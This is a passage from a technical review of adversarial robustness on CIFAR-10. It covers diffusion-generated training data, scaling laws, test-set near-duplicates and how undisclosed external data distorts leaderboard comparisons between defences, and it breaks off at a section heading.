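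They also proved a bound that explains what a good generator needs. Write $\mathrm{Rob}(h, \mathcal{D})$ for the average distance from an image to the nearest input that classifier $h$ gets wrong. For a real distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a generated one $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ with the same class proportions,

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})\big| \le W(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}}),$$

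where $W$ is the average distance by which one would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real distribution. If $W$ is small, robustness learned on generated images carries over to real ones.

Nobody can easily compute $W$ from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimate closeness with a substitute. They train networks to tell real from generated images while an attacker may alter each image by up to $\varepsilon$, and write $R_\varepsilon$ for the best accuracy possible. Their measure is the area between that accuracy and chance:

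$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(R_\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d\varepsilon.$$

When no attacker had altered the images, a small standard network, ResNet-18, told diffusion images from real ones 98.3% of the time. Very small changes by an attacker made the two nearly indistinguishable, but this was not true of images from the GANs. ARC ranked seven generators exactly in order of their usefulness for robust training, while FID's ranking was off by 1.7 places on average. Seven is a small sample, but two independent teams reached the same conclusion about FID.

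Images generated by diffusion models can even replace the training set. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million of them, with no real images, and it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 original images. Gowal and colleagues measured 58.43% for a WideResNet-28-10 also trained without real images, four points above their baseline.

### From one million images to 300 million

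The table lists CIFAR-10 results at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Each score is the lowest that RobustBench records for that model, except in two rows, where the scores come from papers. RobustBench gives the number of generated images in a note beside each entry but does not name the generator.

| Paper | Generated images | Generator | Architecture | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
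| *Uncovering the Limits* | None | – | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | DDPM | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.58 (paper) |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | DDPM | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | DDPM | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | Not named in the entry | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | Not named in the entry | WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58 |
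| Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million | DDPM | WideResNet-34-10 | 60.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million | EDM | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | EDM | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | EDM, PFGM++ or DG | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | EDM, PFGM++ or DG | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 million | EDM | Vision transformer | 72.03 (paper) |

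The WideResNet-70-16 rows allow a rough comparison with external data. In *Uncovering the Limits*, 500,000 images from Tiny Images raised this network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. One million generated images produced about three quarters of that gain, and 100 million produced slightly more than the full gain. Each generated image therefore helps far less than a real one. The run with 100 million images also lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so some of its advantage may come from longer training.

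In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.56% robust accuracy with external images and 64.20% with a million generated images, so external data was still slightly ahead.

In one comparison, however, generated images gave higher certified accuracy than external images. Using randomised smoothing, Sehwag and colleagues reached 66.2% with ten million generated images, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues with external images.

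In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, which needs only about 20 steps per image and has a lower FID than DDPM. They scored 4.6 points higher than Gowal and colleagues with the same architecture and half as many images, and beat every earlier result that used external data. A later team gained only 0.38 points more by redesigning the network and training it with the same number of generated images.

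Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to separate the effects of network size, number of images and image quality. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images each. The images came from EDM, from a related model called PFGM++, and from a diffusion model with discriminator guidance (DG), in which a second network steers the sampling. By varying the number of sampling steps, they produced seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of images and $F$ for the FID, it simplifies to

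$$L(N, D, F) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{v}.$$

They estimated the constants $A$, $B$ and $E$ and the exponents from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. If $v$ is positive, poor images therefore set a minimum loss that adding more of them cannot lower.

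Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more images. With the worst images, the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With PFGM++ images, those figures are about 3.6 and 2.7. By choosing sizes this way, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network a third the size of Wang's that scored about a point higher for the same training computation. Their record model needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

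The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many. This is a long extrapolation from models that score at most 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues support the 90% figure with a small study in which people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In roughly a tenth of the images, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted, although the limit of 8/255 is supposed to prevent this.

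FID ranked generators badly in earlier comparisons between very different designs, such as GANs and diffusion models. It may track usefulness much better in the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, who mostly varied the sampling steps of a single model. Their formula should not be used to predict how an unrelated generator would perform.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In 2025, Wu and colleagues applied Wang's training method to one and reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) raised this to 72.03% by using the diffusion model a second time. While the classifier trains on attacked images, an additional loss term trains it to match the features that the frozen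 diffusion model computes internally.

The additional term also helps without generated images. It raised a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone from 55.27% to 57.71%. A paper could truthfully report the 57.71% result as using no generated data, but the result still depends on a generative model. Because the diffusion model acts as a teacher, it belongs in the data condition even when no generated images are used.

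Early gains on ImageNet were modest. Gowal and colleagues added five million diffusion images and gained 0.86 points with a large network and 0.18 with a smaller one. Huang and colleagues report much larger gains from four million generated images. One architecture gained 4.9 points, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and a vision transformer gained 3.3. Their networks started from the weights of DINOv3, a vision model trained on a far larger image collection. The gains are still meaningful because the models with and without generated images started from the same weights. But the final scores, up to 56.42% with an additional loss term, depend on external data and cannot be compared with those of networks trained on ImageNet alone.

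### The case that nothing comes from outside

Wang and colleagues describe their models as using "only generated data (no external datasets)", and Gowal and colleagues make the same claim for their CIFAR-10 results. They reason that a generator trained only on the benchmark's 50,000 images contains no information about frogs or trucks from any other source.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $S$ be the training set, drawn from the unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $G$ be a set of images computed from $S$ and random numbers. Then

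$$I(\mathcal{D}; G \mid S) = 0.$$

The generated images add no information about the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ beyond what the training set contains. This holds for a million images or 300 million, and for any generator design chosen without looking at other data from $\mathcal{D}$.

Generated data is useless in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The natural generator estimates the class mean as $\hat\theta_n$, the average of the $n$ real examples, and outputs new examples $\tilde{y}\hat\theta_n + \sigma z$. Averaging a million of these gives $\hat\theta_n$ again, with a little added noise. Any generator and the final classifier together form one learning algorithm that uses only $n$ real examples, so the lower bound on robust error applies to the pair.

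Since generated images help so much on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training must leave much of the information in the 50,000 images unused. A network can memorise those images and their attacked versions, but a constant supply of new ones forces it to learn something more general. A good enough generator can provide much of the gain from external images without any new photographs, so that gain doesn't by itself prove that CIFAR-10 contains too little information for robust classification.

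This argument is sound, but it only shows that generated images are not external data. It doesn't make a model trained with them comparable to one trained without them.

### The case for counting them

One objection is that generated images are a hidden way of adding computation. Extra computation explains little of the gain from the first million images. Gowal and colleagues, in their comparison of generators, trained each WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs, with or without a million generated images, and the diffusion images still added 6.29 points. The final classifier used no more computation than the baseline, although training the generator and sampling from it did. Training longer on the original images would not replace the generated ones, because adversarially trained networks overfit. The objection is stronger at larger scales. Training for 2,000 epochs means processing 100 million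 images in total, so using a generated set that large takes correspondingly more computation.

Generated images also bring in knowledge from the generator's design. The four neural generators in the first table learned from the same 50,000 images and supplied the same number of new ones, but they led to scores from 55.51% to 60.73%. This five-point difference reflects years of research on image generation. But research also went into WideResNets and the TRADES loss, and nobody calls those extra data. The difference is a reason to name the generator and compare models that used the same one, as one would with an architecture.

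Treating generated images as augmentation, like cropping or flipping, is the opposite mistake. A crop depends on one image and a simple rule, whereas a generated image depends on the whole training set and millions of learned weights. The resulting images also differ. When Gowal and colleagues looked for each image's nearest neighbour, it was a training image for 90% of images from mixup, an augmentation that blends two pictures, but for 29% of diffusion images.

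### How outside data gets in

The strongest reason for caution is that the helper models may have been trained on external images. If they were, the claim of no external data is false, even if every image in the final set is synthetic.

The most obvious way for outside data to enter is through the generator's training set. Gowal and colleagues limited their study to generators trained on the original training set, except for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced benchmark with 200 of ImageNet's classes. There they used a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, which includes photographs from outside the benchmark, and kept only generated images of the 200 classes. Robust accuracy rose by 5.10 points, more than on SVHN or CIFAR-100, where the generators were trained only on the benchmark's own data. The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gain to the outside photographs.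 The main text states the generator's source, but a footnote about labelling names a different generator for the same benchmark.

Outside data can also influence a generator that was not trained on any outside images. Huang and colleagues note that recent diffusion models train faster when their internal features are aligned with those of large pre-trained vision models. The training data listed for the generator may then include only ImageNet, even though the vision model used for alignment was trained on a much larger collection.

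Outside data could also enter through the labelling model, but this probably matters little for CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues used labelling models trained only on the benchmark, with test accuracies of 95.68% and 99.0% respectively, so outside pre-training could improve accuracy only slightly. Even when Gowal and colleagues used a labelling model with only 74.47% accuracy, the WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, within 2.6 points of the result with their usual labels. Outside pre-training could matter more on harder benchmarks, where a labelling model trained from scratch makes many more mistakes.

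The metric used to select a generative model brings in the least outside information. FID normally relies on a network trained on ImageNet, and Gowal and colleagues kept the version of BigGAN with the best FID, so strictly speaking ImageNet influenced their choice. But picking one of 100 saved versions conveys fewer than seven bits of information, whereas a set of pre-trained weights can carry many millions. Sehwag and colleagues also computed FID with a network trained only on CIFAR-10, and StyleGAN still came first. A paper should mention such a metric when describing its method, but it would be unreasonable to call the result externally trained because of it.

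### Text-to-image generators

Suppose a team uses a commercial text-to-image model to generate a million pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and trucks, shrinks them to 32×32 pixels and adds them to the training set. These images are synthetic, like those from DDPM, but the generator learned from a huge collection $V$ of web images. The new images therefore depend on $V$ as well as on $S$, and the equation above no longer holds. They can contain information about frogs that is missing from the benchmark's 5,000 frog pictures.

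Images from a generator trained on external data should themselves count as external data. If one team trains a model on 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images, and another trains a generator on those pictures and then trains its model on 500,000 generated samples, the same photographs influence both models. Yet under a rule that covered only the final training set, only the first team would count as having used external data.

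Images from a text-to-image model count as extra data even if the model stores general patterns rather than the photographs it was trained on. Pre-trained weights also store general patterns, and they are a recognised form of external data. Fine-tuning the model on CIFAR-10 does not change this, because its earlier training still influences the images it produces.

Images from a web-trained generator might also help very little, because they may not look much like CIFAR-10. Randomly chosen pictures from Tiny Images hardly helped. A small gain would not change where the data came from. None of the CIFAR-10 generators named above was a text-to-image model, so these results do not show how large the gain would be. Measuring it would require training one copy of a generator on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 plus web images, then training the same classifier in the same way on an equal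 number of samples from each. Even then, the second generator might have an unfair advantage, because its training data may include CIFAR-10's test images, which also came from the web.

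## Can added images resemble the test set closely enough to inflate the score?

Added photographs can inflate the score if copies of test images are among them. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so a team that takes extra training data from that collection may pick up test images or near-duplicates (images almost identical to a test image). Carmon and colleagues screened for these before training, and any they missed are very unlikely to explain their gain. Generated images are harder to judge, because a generator that has learned what frogs look like will produce some pictures very close to test images even if it was never trained on the test set.

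Copies matter more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy because robust accuracy has more room to rise. Suppose that a share $q$ of the test images have near-duplicates in the training set, that these images are otherwise no easier than the rest, and that the model has robust accuracy $r$ on the rest. Even if the model is perfectly robust on every copied image, the copies add at most

$$q\,(1-r)$$

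to the score. For the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier, $1-r$ is about 0.05. For robust accuracy it is often 0.4 or more, so the same copies can do roughly ten times as much damage.

The copies don't need correct labels either, since a network can learn from an unlabelled copy of a test image to keep its prediction stable around that image.

### How Carmon and colleagues screened Tiny Images

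Carmon and colleagues scaled each colour value to lie between 0 and 1 and measured the distance between every image $x$ in the collection and every test image $x'$:

$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{3072}(x_j-x'_j)^2}.$$

They discarded any image within 2000/255, or about 7.84, of a test image. The threshold came from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who had earlier collected a second CIFAR-10 test set from Tiny Images. This distance corresponds to a typical difference of 36 levels out of 255 in each colour value. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74 on this scale, so the discarded region extends far beyond the attacker's reach.

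The screen removed about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million images (17%), and almost none of these were real duplicates. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) shows a random sample of the removed images, most of which are unrelated to the nearest test image. Many are nearly monochrome, and two pale, uniform images differ little at any pixel even when they show different things.

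That paper proposes a narrower screen. It removes every image within 3.0 of a test image. Between 3.0 and 7.84, it removes an image only if the pair is also nearly identical on two other measures, LPIPS and SSIM. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal representations of the two images, and SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. The screen marked about 24,000 images as duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, which should include the 10,000 test images themselves. The rest included blurred, shifted and recoloured versions, and some with added text or logos. Without a screen, Carmon and colleagues' selection classifier would probably have ranked many of these highly, since it selected for resemblance to CIFAR-10.

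Screening can fail, though. The same paper found that a screen used in earlier work by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had left exact copies of CIFAR-100 test images in the collection.

### What the threshold could miss

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two files show the same photograph. A copy brightened by 37 levels out of 255 falls outside the threshold, although a person would recognise it at once. A mirrored copy can be even further away. Carmon and colleagues flip training images at random, so a mirrored copy that passed the screen would be flipped back into the test image about half the time.

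*Out-distribution aware Self-training* describes the images it inspected beyond the threshold of 7.84 as substantially different from the test images, and says the threshold probably catches all duplicates. However, the paper's narrower screen only takes candidates from within that threshold, so it could not have found a copy further out.

Still, a few missed copies would hardly matter. By the formula above, copies could explain Carmon and colleagues' whole gain, from 54.1% to 62.5%, only if they covered at least 18% of the test set. The screen would have had to miss copies of more than 1,800 different test images, all of which were then included in the 500,000 selected pictures.

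Results on a second test set give some further evidence. If the external images contained disguised copies of CIFAR-10 test images, they should help less on other images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* reports the error of an ordinary 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a 2,000-image test set that Recht and colleagues collected. Adding the 500,000 images lowered the error from 3.89% to 3.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.65% to 7.25% on CIFAR-10.1, so they helped at least as much on the newer set.

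This is weak support because the figures measure clean accuracy, and with 2,000 images the sampling error is about 0.6 points. CIFAR-10.1 also comes from Tiny Images, and Carmon and colleagues screened their added images only against the original CIFAR-10 test set, so those images may include copies of images in CIFAR-10.1.

The test set influenced their data in one small way, because they chose which saved version of the selection classifier to use partly by its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Like choosing a generator by its FID, this conveys only a few bits of information about the test set, so the effect on robust accuracy is probably negligible. They could have avoided it by using a separate validation set.

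### Near-duplicates within CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10's own training set already contains near-duplicates of its test images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for them with a method that tolerates small edits. They trained a small network on the training images, using random alterations so that it would learn to ignore shifts and similar changes. They then compared images by the network's internal features instead of their pixels. For each test image they took the closest training image, and one annotator went through the pairs in order of distance and sorted them into four categories:

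- exact duplicates, with almost all pixels approximately identical;
- near-duplicates, which come from the same camera shot but differ in processing;
- very similar images, whose differences are visible only at a second glance;
- different images.

The annotator stopped after labelling 20 pairs in a row "different". The search found 286 test images with a counterpart in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. None was an exact duplicate, and most were near-duplicates as the list defines them. Frogs had the most, with 59, and cats the fewest, with 11. Recht and colleagues had put the overlap between training and test images at 8%, so the count depends heavily on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates.

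A 110-layer network made no errors on the test images with counterparts in the training set, while its error on the full test set was 5.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and published the result as ciFAIR. On this test set, the error of six architectures rose by an average of 0.41 points. Only two of them swapped ranks, and their errors had previously differed by 0.01 points.

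Even this small rise probably overstates the effect of the duplicates. The 110-layer network's error went from 5.26% to 5.77%, or about 51 more mistakes. Deleting the 286 images, all of which it had classified correctly, would have raised its error by only about 0.15 points. Most of the increase must come from the replacements. The network misclassified about 16% of them, three times its usual rate. Barz and Denzler checked each replacement by hand to avoid such a shift, but a new test set can easily be a little harder than the old one.

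Later work has sometimes exaggerated the result. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 9–14% drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the original figures are relative increases in error. For WideResNet-28-10, the error rose from 3.89% to 4.25%.

The effect on robust accuracy could be larger. For a model that scores 57%, the 286 duplicates can account for at most 1.3 points. Using the 8% count instead raises this limit to about 3.7 points. But every model trained on CIFAR-10 has the same duplicates in its training data, so they raise all scores and do little to explain differences between defences.

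### What Pan and colleagues found in generated images

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 can in principle pass these duplicates on by producing variations of a training image that has a near-duplicate in the test set. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that very large generated sets naturally contain images highly similar to test images, so that models "effectively train on near-duplicates of test instances". They call this an implicit information advantage and conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises.

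Their abstract reports three findings:

1. Generated datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training data is.
2. Similarity and robustness are directly correlated across test images, and the images that benefit most have the highest similarity scores.
3. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, for example the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

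Similarity here means closeness in feature space, as in Barz and Denzler's search, so a generated image can count as very similar even if its pixels differ. The abstract omits the feature network, the distance measure, the generators and all accuracies. It supports the direction of the three findings, but readers can't tell from it how large the effects are or whether a person would consider the closest generated images near-duplicates.

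### Similarity without leakage

All three findings are compatible with a generator that has simply learned the distribution well. The first finding is partly a result of the number of images. Among $n$ random images that vary in $k$ independent ways, the distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/k}$. If $k$ were 20, a set a thousand times larger would bring the nearest neighbour about 29% closer, even if every image were a real photograph. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of generated and original images.

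Gowal and colleagues had already compared generators by how close their images came to the test set, using the features of a standard image network. They considered this closeness a merit because it showed that diffusion images covered the real distribution best. Pan and colleagues suggest that a similar closeness could inflate the score.

The answer depends on whether the test set influenced the training data. A generator that depends only on the training set and random numbers adds no information about the underlying distribution, and for the same reason it adds none about the test images. With such a generator, if the training and test sets are independent samples, the score is an unbiased estimate of the score on any new sample from the same distribution. On average, a different set of 10,000 photographs from that distribution would have equally close neighbours among the generated images,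 and the model would do equally well on it.

On this reading, high similarity alone cannot inflate the score as a measure of robustness on images like those in CIFAR-10. It may still make the score a poor measure of robustness on images unlike them, which would be a fair criticism of the benchmark. The argument has exceptions. CIFAR-10's training and test sets are not fully independent, because of the duplicates that Barz and Denzler found. A team might also use test scores to choose its generator or decide when to stop training, or use a generator trained on web images that included the test images.

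Pan and colleagues' second finding has a similar explanation. Some photographs are typical of their class, such as a side view of a car against a plain background. A good generator produces many pictures like these, so a model trained on them should improve most on typical test images. The correlation would appear even if no generated image copied any test image.

The 1% experiment is different because it uses the test set to select images. Picking 10,000 images out of a million can convey up to about 81,000 bits of information, some of it about individual test images, so a score from a model trained on the selected 1% would be invalid as a benchmark result. The experiment is still a legitimate diagnostic, and it shows that a small set chosen this way can be very effective. It does not show that the full set, which nobody chose by looking at the test images, gives an unfair advantage.

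The third finding is also less surprising than it looks, because a small share of the images can provide most of the gain even when they aren't selected for similarity. With one million diffusion images, Gowal and colleagues got nearly three quarters of the gain they got with 100 million. Comparing the gain from the most similar 1% with the gain from a random 1% would better show how much similarity matters.

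Even a clear advantage over random images would not prove that the model had benefited from copies, because images close to real photographs may simply be better examples of their class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why the most realistic examples may not be the most useful. In its Gaussian simulation, the synthetic examples had class means of $c\mu$ instead of the real $\mu$. When $c > 1$, the synthetic classes were further apart than the real ones, and a classifier trained only on synthetic examples did better than one trained on real examples. However, the simulation relies on the true $\mu$, which a real generator would have to estimate.

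### Controls that would separate the two

The easiest control is to drop test images that have near-duplicates in the training data and recompute the score without retraining. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) did this for models trained on large image collections and found that near-duplicates "barely affect the results". For its largest model, it also removed fewer than 50,000 duplicates from the roughly 300 million training images before training. These results concern clean accuracy, where duplicates can add little. The method has a drawback for robust accuracy, because the dropped images may also be the typical, easy ones. Any comparison should therefore include a model trained without the added images and scored on the same reduced test set.

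Removing the closest training images and retraining is more informative. Carmon and colleagues in effect did this for external images by screening them very strictly before training, and the large gain remained. For generated images, a fall in the score after removal would still be ambiguous, because the closest images may also be the most realistic. The team could resolve this by setting aside a second sample of real images that was not used to train the generator or the classifier and, in a separate run, removing the same number of generated images closest to that sample. If removing the test images' neighbours lowers the test score more, the model had benefited from resemblance to particular test images.

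A team could run a similar test without removing any images by drawing two independent sets from the same generator and training one model on each. By chance, some test images will have a very close match in only one set. The team could then check whether these test images are more often robust in the model trained with the match. Because both models are compared on the same test images, how typical each image is no longer matters.

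The most direct control is a newly collected test set $T'$. Let $R_T$ be robust accuracy on the old test set and $R_{T'}$ on the new one, and train the same architecture with and without the added images. The inflation is then approximately

$$\big[R_T^{\text{with}} - R_T^{\text{without}}\big] - \big[R_{T'}^{\text{with}} - R_{T'}^{\text{without}}\big].$$

Comparing gains instead of scores largely cancels out differences in difficulty between the test sets, such as those caused by ciFAIR's harder replacement images. If the added images help equally on both sets, the difference between the gains is close to zero. CIFAR-10.1 would suit this test for images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10, but it has only 2,000 pictures, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points and the test could miss a small effect. External images from Tiny Images would first need to be screened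 for duplicates of CIFAR-10.1 pictures.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li tested 706 robust models on images from shifted distributions and under unfamiliar attacks. Robustness fell severely, but models that were more robust on the original distribution were also more robust under these shifts, and the relationship was strongly linear. If high scores came mainly from training images that resembled particular test images, this relationship should be much weaker. It does not rule out inflation of a few points in models trained on generated images, which would put those models as a group below the general line.

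## How does an undisclosed data source distort a comparison?

A reader who doesn't know that a model had extra training data will credit the data's contribution to something else, usually the new method. On CIFAR-10 this contribution can be larger than the method's own, because external data typically adds seven to nine points of robust accuracy, while a new training method often adds one or two. Undisclosed data can also make the worse of two methods rank higher.

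### One gap, five causes

Suppose model A has robust accuracy $s_A$ and model B has $s_B$. The gap between them is a sum of several effects:

$$s_A - s_B = M + D + S + T + e.$$

$M$, $D$ and $S$ are the effects of the training method, the training data and the model's size. $T$ is the effect of tuning, which includes the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of which saved version to test, and $e$ is noise. A paper that proposes a new method needs to estimate $M$, but the published scores give only the left-hand side.

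A reader can estimate $S$ roughly from the two architectures and $T$ from the training details, and the usual size of $e$ is known. If $D$ and $M are both unknown, any value of $M$ fits the equation with a suitable $D$. Suppose networks A and B have the same architecture and similar tuning, and A scores four points higher. If both used the same data, the method is worth about four points. If A also used 500,000 external images, the same scores could result from a $D$ of about eight points and an $M$ of about minus four, which would mean the method lowered A's score.

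A larger test set would not help. It would shrink $e$, but $D$ would stay the same size.

### How small method gains are

The noise has two main sources. One is the choice of test images. For a score $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049,$$

or about half a point for a model that scores 60%. A 95% confidence interval is therefore about one point either way.

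A comparison of two models on the same images is more precise, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. If A alone is right on a share $a$ of the images and B alone on a share $b$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

For two models that disagree on 10% of the images, this is about 0.3 points. Papers rarely publish the per-image results that a reader would need to calculate it.

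Training is the other source of variation, and it changed scores by about a quarter of a point when Gowal and colleagues repeated their runs.

Some published method gains are hardly larger than this. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a second network to choose the attack settings during adversarial training. Its WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.61%, compared with 57.20% for Gowal and colleagues' model with the same architecture. Neither used additional real or generated images, so the comparison is fair as far as data goes. The gain is 0.41 points, or 41 test images, and could easily be noise.

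A larger gain comes from Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP), which *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced. Ordinary adversarial training alters the images to raise the loss. AWP also alters the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_w \max_v \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l,$$

where $\rho$ is the loss on attacked images and $\gamma$ a small constant. At each step, the training program moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the update there, and then removes the alteration. The result is a network whose loss changes little when its weights change. With the TRADES loss and no external data, AWP raised robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17%.

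| Source of a gap | Size (points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | 0.2 | Gowal and colleagues, ten runs |
| Choice of test images, two models | 0.3 | Disagreement on 10% of images |
| Choice of test images, one model | 0.5 | Score of 60% |
| LAS-AT | 0.4 | WideResNet-70-16, no extra data |
| AWP | 3.1 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra data |
| Network size | 2.1 | Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 to 34-20 |
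| External data | 7.6 to 8.7 | Gowal and colleagues, two network sizes |

External data has by far the largest effect in the table. A reader who is unsure whether a paper used it can't tell whether any of the other effects is present.

### The same method with and without external data

RobustBench lists AWP twice. A WideResNet-28-10 with external data scores 60.04%, and a WideResNet-34-10 without it scores 56.17%. The gap is 3.87 percentage points, or 387 test images.

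Both models use AWP, so $M$ is zero. The higher-scoring network has the same width but fewer layers, which should put it at a slight disadvantage, so $S$ is probably a little below zero. The data effect is then probably somewhat more than 3.87 points, unless tuning differences contributed.

A reader who didn't know about the extra data might conclude from the gap that shallower networks are more robust, or that one model was much better tuned. If the 60.04% had been reported for a new method, the reader would have credited that method with a 3.9-point improvement over AWP, even though the method contributed nothing.

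The paper also gives scores without AWP, so readers can separate the two effects. RST is the robust self-training method of Carmon and colleagues.

| | Without AWP (%) | With AWP (%) | Gain from AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no external data | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| RST, external data | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 |
| Gain from external data | 6.45 | 3.88 | |

AWP adds 3.09 points without external data but only 0.52 with it. The paper reports a standard deviation below 0.40 points over five runs, so the smaller gain is barely above the noise. The effects of AWP and external data are not additive, so the share credited to each depends on which is added first. Of the 6.97 points between the lowest and highest scores, data accounts for 6.45 if it is added first and 3.88 if AWP is. The networks trained with and without external data differ in depth, but each gain from AWP compares networks of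 the same architecture.

The overlap probably arises because AWP and external data both reduce the difference between a network's robustness on training images and on new ones. Once one has reduced it, the other has less left to improve.

A reader therefore can't correct for external data by subtracting a standard eight points, because the right correction depends on the method and the attack. A method's gain when trained on CIFAR-10 alone may mostly disappear once external data is available. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which tests models against many kinds of attack, found that extra data improved robustness to most of them, including those that limit the size of each pixel change. But robustness fell significantly against StAdv, which shifts pixels around, and ReColor, which changes colours. If a paper did not mention the extra data, a reader might blame its training method for that weakness.

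The effects of data and tuning are also easy to confuse when both change at once. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) notes that Rebuffi and colleagues combined their million generated images with a different activation function and weight averaging. Each of these two changes raises robust accuracy on its own, so a comparison with Carmon's model meant to show the value of generated images relative to external ones would partly measure the effect of tuning.

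Even with matched data, the choice of baseline can affect the reported gain more than the method does. Jia and colleagues report that combining their method, LAS-AT, with AWP raised robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10 from 53.90% to 55.52%, a gain of 1.62 points. But RobustBench lists an AWP model of the same architecture at 56.17% and the corresponding LAS-AT model at 56.26%, a gain of only 0.09 points. The difference between these gains seems to come mainly from the loss, because AWP scores about two points higher with TRADES than with plain adversarial training.

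### An older, smaller model that ranks higher

The WideResNet-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019, trained with external data, scores 59.53% on RobustBench. The WideResNet-70-16 from LAS-AT, published in 2022 and trained without external data, scores 57.61%. The newer network is 1.92 points lower even though it has about seven times as many parameters and benefits from three more years of research on training methods.

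If external data helped Carmon's model about as much as it helped the WideResNet-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues, the gap splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{1.9}_{\text{gap}} \approx \underbrace{7.6}_{\text{external data}} - \underbrace{5.7}_{\text{method, size and tuning}}.$$

Without external data, Carmon's 2019 model would have scored about 52%, well behind LAS-AT. This is only an estimate, because it takes the effect of the extra data from another team's experiment. But Carmon's model would keep its lead only if that effect were less than 1.9 points, and no controlled experiment with the same 500,000 images on this architecture found an effect close to that small.

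External data gave another WideResNet-70-16 a gain of 8.7 points, but it would be just as wrong to add that gain to LAS-AT's score and predict a result above 66%. The gains from LAS-AT and external data may partly overlap, as those from AWP and external data seem to. Only a training run with both LAS-AT and external data would show their combined gain.

Both papers report their data, and the leaderboard marks it, so nobody has to be misled by this pair. But if a table listed only method, year and score, the field would appear to have gone backwards for three years.

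### The choice of baseline can change the headline

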